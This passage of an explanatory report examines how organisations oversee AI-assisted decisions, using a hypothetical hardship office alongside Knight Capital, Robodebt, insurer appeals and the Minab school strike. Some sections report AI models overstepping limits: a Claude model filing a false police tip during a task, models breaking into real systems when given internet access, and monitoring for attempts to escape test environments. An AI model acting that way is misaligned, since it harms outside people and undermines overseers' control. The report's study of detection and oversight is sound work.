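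Reviewers need to be tested on enough seeded errors to estimate their catch rate reliably. If they catch 12 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Giving each of the eight reviewers one seeded case per day would produce 160 cases in 20 working days and reduce the uncertainty to about 8 percentage points either way. On a day with 240 applications, the eight extra cases take 80 minutes in total and raise the reviewers' load from 83% to 86%.

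Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what people catch when they have enough time and resources. If reviewers catch 80% of seeded errors with plenty of time but 45% on an ordinary day, they need fewer cases. If they catch 45% either way, they probably need better training or better information.

The main weakness of the method is that the office has to invent the mistakes it plants. Staff tend to choose errors that are easy to describe, such as a wrong name, while the software may make subtler ones. To expose this problem, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the software's own errors that reviewers miss by the share of independently seeded errors they miss. If they miss 60% of the software's errors and 20% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 3, and the seeded test greatly overstates how well reviewers catch the software's errors. To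 measure the first share, the office has to thoroughly re-examine a sample of finished cases. It can also make the test more realistic by planting mistakes the software has made before.

Seeded errors may also counter approval fatigue. Ghanem includes them among the conditions for effective review, along with enough time, the relevant evidence, a judgement recorded before the reviewer sees the machine's, and a tested way to halt the system. The reviewer must also be independent of the team that runs the software. Ghanem suggests an indicator for each condition, such as records that lack evidence or the time a halt takes in a drill. In Ghanem's view, someone who approves individual actions without meeting these conditions should not count as providing oversight.

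The list is a good basis for an audit, but it comes from a conceptual paper with no new data. Ghanem also predicts that when volume is high, auditing a sample of bounded actions will catch more errors than having a person approve each one. This is plausible, but Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis that would be refuted if reviewers who must approve every action kept catching errors at the same rate as volume grew.

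### Losing the skill to review

Even reviewers who have enough time may get worse at reviewing if software does the work that taught them how to judge it. One of Ghanem's conditions is that a reviewer can do the task unaided. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing contracts drafted by AI, may be less able to notice what a draft leaves out.

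The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspected growths. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after, covering 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors.

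| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points, though the data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The doctors may have come to depend on the AI's highlighting and searched less carefully when it was off.

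Critics doubted that AI was the cause. The study was observational, so the patients or working conditions may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and suggested that the heavier workload could explain the fall. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill.

The last row of the table gives Osmani's explanation some support. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before AI was introduced, and a loss of unaided skill would not easily explain that on its own. But the study can't separate the two causes, and both may have contributed. Either would be a warning for an office that uses AI to handle more cases, because its reviewers would have more work and less practice at the same time.

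The usual remedy is regular practice without AI, which the World Economic Forum article compares to requiring pilots to fly regularly without autopilot. Reid and colleagues also advise keeping a proportion of decisions for people to make themselves. In the hardship office, each reviewer could decide one application a day from the original documents, without the AI's summary or recommendation. Summarising and deciding would take 22 minutes at the old speeds instead of ten, adding 96 minutes a day across the eight reviewers.

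The office could also use these applications to measure how often the software and an unaided person disagree and, if a second person settled the disagreements, to estimate the software's error rate. But together with the seeded errors, these applications would raise the load from 83% to 89% at 240 applications a day. A ninth reviewer would bring it down to about 80%. A manager who introduces both checks without adding time would make the original problem worse.

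It is unclear how much practice is enough. One application a day may keep an experienced caseworker competent, but a new caseworker who has only worked from AI summaries has no skill to maintain and should learn on complete files first. The office can then periodically test all caseworkers, without AI, on files with planted errors, and give more practice to those whose detection rate falls.

### AI tools that help people check

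AI can also help reviewers examine more in the same time. Reid and colleagues recommend tools that search, group and summarise the logs of AI agents, because no reviewer could read them all. They don't report testing whether reviewers catch more errors with these tools. Experiments on related tasks suggest that this depends on what the tool shows.

Tools that look for faults have done fairly well. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that AI-written criticism helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries, including deliberately misleading ones. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model trained at OpenAI to criticise code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model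 did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

Tools that explain whether a claim is true can lead people to agree with them sooner. Si and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), had 80 people check factual claims with either a language model's explanation or a search engine. Those with the explanation were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Showing people arguments on both sides reduced this over-reliance, but they did not do significantly better than those with the search engine.

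These experiments used older models, and today's tools should find more faults. But a stronger tool helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the software it checks. Ghanem cites two 2026 experiments in which programs written by different AI models failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining several models helped, but less than it would have with independent errors.

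Suppose the hardship office's reviewers catch half of the software's errors unaided. The office then gives them a tool that flags 80% of the errors. They accept its flags but now find only 10% of the errors it misses, so the reviewers and the tool together catch 82%. If the tool runs on the same model as the software and flags only 30% of the errors, and reviewers still find 10% of the rest, the total is 37%, which is worse than having no tool.

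The office can test this by giving reviewers the tool for a random half of the seeded cases and comparing their speed and catch rate with and without it. The test should include past software mistakes that the tool fails to flag, because only the reviewers can catch those. If reviewers work faster with the tool but catch fewer of these mistakes, they are saving time by reading the files less carefully. The office could then show them the flags only after they have recorded their judgement.

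## Carrying out decisions and checking them afterwards

After the hardship office decides an application, it has to send the letter, make the payment and find out whether the decision was right. Software can send the letter and make the payment almost at once. Moving a check from before these steps to afterwards is an easy way to save time, because applicants don't have to wait for it. But the wrong letter may already have gone out by the time someone checks.

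### When a check can wait

People can check an action afterwards if they can undo the harm and someone will notice the fault before it spreads. Filing a document meets both conditions, because a caseworker who finds it in the wrong file can move it. A small payment is less clear, because reclaiming $200 from someone who has already spent it on food would cause new hardship. The office should treat that money as lost and decide how many such losses it can afford. A refusal does not meet the conditions, because the applicant goes without food in the meantime and the office may never hear from her.

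Whether anyone notices a fault depends heavily on the type of work. Reid and colleagues point out that software errors show up quickly, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. Refusing a benefit claim is closer to legal work, so a benefit office can't issue decisions and correct them later, the way a software team can often release code and fix it afterwards.

Errors spread when other people act on them. If the office records the wrong income for an applicant, a caseworker can correct it the next morning. But if the housing department has already used that figure to end her rent subsidy, someone has to correct two decisions, and the office controls only one of them.

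### Exposure

A simple measure of what an office risks by checking afterwards is its exposure:

exposure = actions per day × error rate × detection delay

Detection delay is the time between a wrong action and someone noticing it. With 240 decisions a day and an error rate of 2%, the hardship office makes 4.8 wrong decisions a day. Its exposure is 144 wrong outcomes if it finds the errors after 30 working days, and about 10 if it finds them after two.

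If a fault starts one day and repeats, such as misreading one bank's statements, the 144 are the people it affects before anyone notices. If the mistakes are unrelated and each takes 30 days to find, 144 of them are undiscovered at any given time. This is Little's law again, applied to undiscovered mistakes instead of queued cases.

If AI doubles the volume to 480 applications a day, exposure doubles too, unless the office halves its error rate or finds errors in 15 days instead of 30. Finding errors sooner is often cheaper than preventing them. Cutting the delay from 30 days to two reduces exposure as much as cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.13%.

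The formula leaves out the time an office needs to stop a fault after noticing it. The office should add this to the time it needs to notice the fault, and stopping it can take longer.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The system was conventional software, not AI. This account follows *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the settlement order issued by the US market regulator, the SEC. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

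Knight had written new code for the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and nobody checked his work. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on, so customers' orders carrying that signal started it again. The function had originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was filled, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter it used to do this, and nobody had retested the function.

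The program made over 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. No one could have approved those trades individually, or stopped more than a fraction of them by hand.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened, but it was in an account that mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's $2 million limit, and exceeding the limit didn't stop the orders. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the cause while it kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers as well.

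An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that named the fault, starting at about 8:01, before trading opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so recording the fault didn't ensure that anyone would notice it.

The SEC identified some simple remedies. A second technician could have found the missed server, and the program could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Neither check would have noticeably slowed customers' trades.

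### Automatic halts

An automatic halt stops a process when a measure crosses a limit that people set beforehand. The best-known example is the stock-market circuit breaker, which American exchanges adopted after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock trading pauses for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another pause, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% pauses don't apply late in the afternoon. The breaker doesn't slow trading on ordinary days, but when prices fall sharply it gives people time to find out what is happening. It paused trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

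A halt works only if it is triggered by the right measure. Knight needed a limit on its own orders, because a circuit breaker tied to a market index would not have stopped its trades. They moved 37 stocks by more than 10%, but the market as a whole barely moved.

The limit can also be too tight. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling.

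The hardship office could stop all refusal letters when the software proposes 110 refusals in a day. If the software usually proposes about 80, normal random variation should leave the daily count between roughly 65 and 95 on 19 days out of 20. The halt would catch a sudden, large fault, such as software that reads every new bank statement as showing a high income, but it would miss a fault that affects five people a day.

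The halt should stop as little work as possible. If the office switched off all its AI, staff would need another 172 hours a day to do the work by hand, and applicants would wait. Holding the letters while the software keeps gathering documents would do much less damage.

AI companies also use halts on their own systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors models during testing for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the program flags an attempt, it blocks the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person.

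### How many files to audit

Small, persistent faults call for an audit, in which someone re-examines a random sample of finished cases. Suppose a share p of outcomes is wrong. The chance that a random file is right is 1 − p, so the chance that n files are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor has at least a 95% chance of seeing an error when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If 2% of outcomes are wrong, she needs to check 149 files. At 12 files a day, or 5% of the office's 240, that takes 13 working days.

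| Share of outcomes that are wrong | Files needed | Working days at 12 a day | Wrong outcomes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 | About 60 |
| 5% | 59 | 5 | About 60 |
| 2% | 149 | 13 | About 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 25 | About 60 |

The last column hardly changes because the auditor sees one file in 20. Each wrong outcome has a one in 20 chance of reaching her, so it takes about 60 of them to make it 95% likely that she sees at least one. That number depends on the share of cases she audits. It would fall to about 30 if she audited 10%, and rise to about 120 if volume doubled and she still read 12 files a day. An office that speeds up its decisions therefore has to expand its audits in proportion, or it will harm more people before it discovers the problem.

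These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she recognises half, she needs to check about twice as many files. She should work from the original documents, since a faulty summary could mislead her as it misled the caseworker. Checking the 12 files takes 4.4 hours a day, at 22 minutes a file.

Finding one error also doesn't show that anything has changed, because the office already expects some. To detect a rise from 2% to 8%, it could investigate whenever a week's 60 files contain four or more errors. That rule would detect the rise in its first week about 72% of the time and give a false alarm about one week in 30. Finding no errors in 149 files suggests that the error rate is below 2%, but not that it is zero.

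### Delays, staged release and undo

The audit is much more useful if the office first tries new software on a small share of applications. Suppose it uses the software on 12 applications a day and audits all of them. If the software gets 2% wrong, the auditor still needs 13 working days, but by then the software has produced about three wrong outcomes instead of 60. The other 228 daily applicants wait 13 days longer for the improvement, which seems a small drawback.

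The trial has to include the conditions that might cause a failure. Knight had installed its new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. But the trading programme the code was written for didn't begin until 1 August, so the gradual installation had little chance of revealing the fault before then. An office that tested its software only on simple applications would make the same mistake.

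The procedure for undoing a change needs testing as well. Knight's technicians didn't know what the servers would do without the new code, and they made matters worse by removing it. The hardship office should practise returning to its old software on a copy of its records, and time the switch.

None of the following tools requires a person to approve every case.

| Tool | Example in the hardship office | Cost in speed |
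|---|---|---|
| Delay before an action takes effect | Hold refusal letters overnight and look at the day's refusals together | Up to a day for each refused applicant |
| Staged release | Try new software on 12 applications a day | Other applicants get the improvement 13 working days later |
| Undo | Keep earlier versions of records and software | Almost none, apart from practice |
| Automatic halt | Stop refusal letters at 110 proposed refusals | None until it trips, then every refusal waits |
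| Log | Record what the software and the caseworker did | Almost none until someone reads it |
| Named owner | Give one manager the power to stop the letters | None |
| Appeal | Have a second caseworker look again | None for other applicants, if the office has staff for it |

The overnight hold is more useful than it may seem, because someone who sees 15 refusals of one bank's customers together has reason to be suspicious. It is a poor choice for approvals, because the applicant needs the money and a mistaken approval costs the office only $200.

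### A false tip in Philadelphia

A log helps with detection only if someone reads it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It indicated on the site's form that it might have information about a case.

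The police knew nothing about the false tip until Anthropic told them 81 days after it was submitted, on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

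The impact was small largely because of the website's spam filter, which Anthropic didn't control. The police could hardly have found the fault, since the form exists to collect claims from strangers. Only Anthropic had both a record of what the model had done and a reason to look. If the model had filed one such tip a day, it could have filed about 80 before the police heard of the first.

Another case shows that a fault can go unnoticed in a log for months. During security tests, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems after a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the company found a fourth incident, from January,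 only after it identified the missing set in August.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. No team of people could have read that many records, so software can greatly speed up checking. But the earlier search, which missed the January incident, also relied on AI. Anthropic had chosen that method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

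### What to log, and who owns it

A useful log lets an outsider reconstruct a decision without asking the people who made it. For each application, the hardship office should record:

- the documents the software used, in the version it saw, and any it couldn't get;
- the version of the software, its settings and the limits in force;
- its summary, score and recommendation, as the caseworker saw them;
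- who decided, when, and for what reasons;
- what the office then did, and any later correction.

The office can test the log by giving ten finished cases to someone from another department and asking her to explain each outcome. If she can't, an appeal tribunal probably can't either. The log should also keep entries from different sources separate. Knight lost time because a single account held trades from several sources.

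Each kind of action also needs a named owner who receives the alerts and can stop the process without asking permission. Knight sent its 97 emails to a group, and nobody acted on them. For refusal letters, the owner might be the caseworkers' manager, with a deputy for when she is away. The office should judge her partly by how quickly she stops a planted fault in a drill, because judging her only by the number of letters sent gives her a reason to hesitate before stopping the process.

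### Why appeals are not enough

An appeal is the only one of these tools that the affected person starts. That person may know things that aren't in any file, so an office needs appeals even if its audits are excellent. But few people appeal, so an office that relies on appeals to discover its mistakes will miss most of them.

The health policy organisation KFF has collected figures on American insurers in two reports. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers individual plans sold on HealthCare.gov, and *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests for approval before treatment.

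| | HealthCare.gov plans | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in 2024 | About 85 million claims | 4.1 million requests |
| Share that patients or doctors appealed | About 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | About 34% | 80.7% |

The success rates don't measure how many refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because a doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. The 0.3% appeal rate also makes patients look more passive than they are, since the 85 million refusals include duplicate claims and paperwork errors that nobody would appeal. Still, no one challenged about 3.6 million of the Medicare Advantage refusals. If a fifth of those were wrong, that would be over 700,000, nearly twice the number reversed on appeal.

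Many people don't know that they can appeal. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

Suppose 2% of the hardship office's 80 daily refusals are wrong, or 1.6 a day. If 11.5% of those applicants appeal, the office receives about one justified appeal a week. If 0.3% appeal, it waits about 208 working days for the first. The office's applicants are short of money and often in crisis, so the lower rate may be closer to the truth. Appeals also never reveal wrongful approvals.

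An office can make appeals more useful by having some refusals reviewed automatically. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 these plans overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed, compared with 47% for Medicaid plans and 43% for HealthCare.gov plans, which have no such automatic review. A government inspector has suggested that plans recheck their refusals more carefully when they know an outsider may see them. That is plausible, though the three markets differ in many other ways. The hardship office could send a random tenth of its refusals to an independent caseworker, whether or not the applicant asks. At ten minutes each, reviewing eight refusals a day would take 80 minutes.

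### Robodebt

A fault may continue even after successful appeals. In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated method, later known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. It spread people's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to owe money.

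Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, often by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. This made the process much faster for the government, which went from starting about 20,000 of these reviews a year to about 20,000 a week at Robodebt's peak.

From March 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The government didn't challenge these rulings in the tribunal's higher division, which publishes its decisions, and it kept using averaging against other people. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, 32 months after the first ruling and days before a court declared one such debt invalid. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. A judge later found that the scheme had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from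 about 433,000 people.

Slow detection explains little of this, since government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful. No one had both the power to stop the scheme and a reason to do so. The refunds also couldn't undo all the harm. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme.

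The hardship office can treat each successful appeal as evidence about other cases. If a tribunal reverses a refusal because the software misread a bank statement, the manager should act the same day to stop refusals that rely on that bank's statements. Staff can then search the log for everyone else refused on the same basis and reopen their applications without waiting for an appeal.

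## When an adversary or an emergency sets the pace

The hardship office can hold its refusal letters overnight because nothing outside the office forces it to send them that day. Other decisions have deadlines the organisation can't move, for example when a missile is in the air, a river has flooded a town or attackers have learned of a flaw in a company's software.

Suppose a flood brings the office 1,200 applications in one day, five times the usual number. Its eight reviewers can decide at most 288 of them, and many of the other 912 households need food that night. The office has four options.

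| Option | In the flood | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Act within pre-authorised limits | Software immediately pays $100 to each household at a flooded address, up to $120,000 in total | Some people who don't qualify get money |
| Guarantee a minimum time for a person | No refusal goes out until a reviewer has spent ten minutes on it | Refusals and exceptions wait for days |
| Prepare decisions in advance | Before the rainy season, managers list the streets at risk and settle who qualifies | The list may be out of date when the flood comes |
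| Accept being slower | Larger grants wait until reviewers are free | Some families wait weeks for a new cooker |

To choose among them, the office can extend its earlier rule for when a review is worthwhile. An unmovable deadline adds the harm done by waiting, D, to the cost of the review, R:

p × c × L > R + D

If 10% of emergency payments would go to people who don't qualify, and reviewers catch half of those, reviewing a $100 payment prevents an average loss of $5. The review also costs $5, so it isn't worth making anyone wait a night for food. Reviewing a refusal still prevents $20 of losses for $5, and the wait adds little harm because a refusal would leave the applicant without money anyway.

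An organisation should also ask who set the deadline. A commander can't change when an incoming missile will hit, but he can change the timetable for an attack he is planning. The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military that shortens its own time for checking targets can't then use the lack of time as an excuse.

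### Limits set before the attack

Some weapons have to fire before anyone could approve the shot. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the American policy group ARI, gives the example of Trophy, which protects vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds. People can control such a system only beforehand, by deciding when to switch it on and what it may fire at. This is a good use of pre-authorised limits, because waiting would be fatal and the target is a projectile rather than a person.

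However, the limits can be too broad. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile, partly because its criteria for recognising missiles were very broad. The people who set those criteria had much longer to think than the operator did. ARI puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds, and considers the operator to have been more a witness than a decision-maker.

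Using AI to deliver information faster is easier to defend than using it to fire faster. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites a general who says AI cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The enemy sets the pace in this case, and a crew that receives a false warning will usually lose only some time and fuel.

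### 2,000 targets in 96 hours

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned many of their strikes with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. As CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains, Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike them. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, help staff search and summarise documents.

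Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said under oath that Maven had enabled US forces to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the statement is authentic. Terra Daily's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports that the government filed the statement to defend the gas turbines that power a data centre owned by Musk's company xAI. Stanley therefore had a reason to emphasise how much AI had helped.

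His sworn figure works out at one target every 2.9 minutes, but it doesn't show how long people spent on each. Many teams can review targets at the same time, and staff may have prepared a target years earlier. If each target got two hours of staff time, 500 targets a day would require 1,000 staff hours, or about 83 people on 12-hour shifts. If each got two minutes, two people could do it.

To estimate the review time, an outsider would need to know how many people checked the targets, how long they spent, and how many targets they rejected. The rejections matter because a list of struck targets leaves out the ones reviewers rejected.

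### How commanders could use the saved time

American commanders say that AI speeds up the analysis and leaves the judgement to people. Admiral Brad Cooper leads Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East. He said in March that AI can do in seconds work that took hours or days, but that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop. Joseph Votel, who held the same post from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command had often left intelligence unused because it had too few analysts. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it.

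The best argument for their view comes from Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Maven programme. CSIS quotes his estimate that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, a target that took ten staff hours would get 18 minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting, staff could spend the same 18 minutes on analysis and finish about 33 times as fast.

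Whether they keep those minutes depends on how commanders use the time saved. American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. With ten times as many targets and the same staff, each target would get an hour, up from the old 18 minutes. But Maven also let 20 soldiers do the work of 2,000 in the exercises mentioned earlier. With the old number of targets and a hundredth of the staff, each target would get six minutes. With both changes, it would get 36 seconds. These sums rest on one man's rough estimate, but they show how a faster tool can leave people either more time to judge each target or far less.

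CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour because it lets people check the labels that AI puts on images. But CSIS cites no measurement of how well people check those labels under pressure.

Striking targets may not have been what limited the pace of the war. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the conflict went on. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein says that leaders confused speed and scale with victory.

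### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to the Associated Press. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars had identified 123 of the dead as children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

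The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." But Cooper testified that the attack "correlated" with American strikes, which Airwars says were aimed at an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. At the end of November the Pentagon still hadn't published its inquiry, so most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

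The school had once been part of the neighbouring base. A wall was built between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. This tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

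Bloomberg published the fullest account in September 2026, based on officials involved in the inquiry. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises its findings, which are more cautious than that headline. They describe three failures that contributed to the strike:

- **Old intelligence.** The database still listed a military site, although a satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.
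- **Staff cuts.** The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site.
- **Reliance on AI under time pressure.** Staff used Maven to do in minutes what had taken hours. Some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it didn't flag the school.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The company and some of the staff disagreed about whose job it was to notice old intelligence, which is a failure of accountability whether or not the software caused the strike.

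### What remains disputed

Journalists and analysts disagree about how the school became a target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says the target list that included the school was AI-generated, but that AI's role in the strike is unclear. Albergotti (2026) interviewed former officers for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They thought the compound was probably on a list that people had built over decades, and said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

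Claude's role is also uncertain. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) disputes accounts of a "Claude-based system" making core decisions, and describes the chatbot as one component of Maven.

These accounts can be reconciled. People could have put the school on the list years ago, and their successors could have relied on software to catch the mistake. If so, AI did not choose the school, but misplaced confidence in AI removed one of the last chances to save it. This is the most plausible reading of the reports so far, but the unpublished inquiry could overturn it. Radio Zamaneh notes that it is still unclear whether timing, operational pressure or a failed final review played a part.

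### Whether more time would have helped

The mistake began when information in the analyst's tool did not reach the target database. The wall had stood for about ten years by the time of the strike, so the speed of the campaign can't explain why the record was wrong, though it may explain why nobody corrected it in time.

More time for the final approval would have helped only if someone had used it to check information outside the file. Albergotti's sources said that people normally review targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but that reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt this one. A commander who studied the file for another hour would still have read that the target was a naval base. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, he had the power to cancel the strike but lacked epistemic access.

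An hour would have been ample for a different kind of check, such as comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet, where even Iranian business listings included the school. If that took 15 minutes per target, checking the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 250 staff hours, or a 12-hour shift for 21 people. The single civilian-harm specialist left at Central Command, working 32 hours over two days, would have had less than two minutes per target, while the original team of ten, working the same hours, would have had 19 minutes.

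A formal process called target vetting also checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. It is optional, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it for Minab. A former intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

Commanders can fairly reply that surprise matters on the first day of a war, and that a delay would have given Iran time to move missiles and people, though not buildings. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, according to the Associated Press. Leaving one of them off the list until someone had checked it need not have delayed the other strikes, so waiting would probably have done little harm and might have prevented an enormous loss.

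Preparing decisions in advance gives people time to think, but the main danger is that the decisions go out of date. Each one therefore needs an expiry date. The hardship office could recheck its list of flood-prone streets every spring, and a military could refuse to strike a building unless someone had confirmed its use in the past month.

### More AI in the checks

Central Command has since changed how it verifies targets. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The command has also added more publicly available information and stricter rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

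Using more AI to counter overreliance on AI is sensible here because software can compare images of thousands of buildings without fatigue, and a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check. A less obvious risk is that analysts will assume an unflagged target is safe to strike, much as mammogram readers trusted AI when it failed to mark a cancer. Central Command could measure this by planting errors, such as known schools with outdated records, and counting how many the software and the analysts each catch.

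The changes also only partly fix the original fault. Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so a mistake it flags for one team may remain in the record for everyone else. The Decoder notes that the main database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years behind schedule.

More software doesn't replace the specialists either. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme that ran from 2022 to 2025 and called for mapping civilians' locations before an attack. A former official told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped work on updating the Pentagon's lists of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals. No enemy set a deadline for these tasks, and staff could have done them in peacetime.

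Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because a military then can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, proposes something like an automatic halt after grave harm to civilians, with a pause, an independent audit and a public account. The Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month for a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, but it had published no findings nine months after Minab.

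### The twenty-second check

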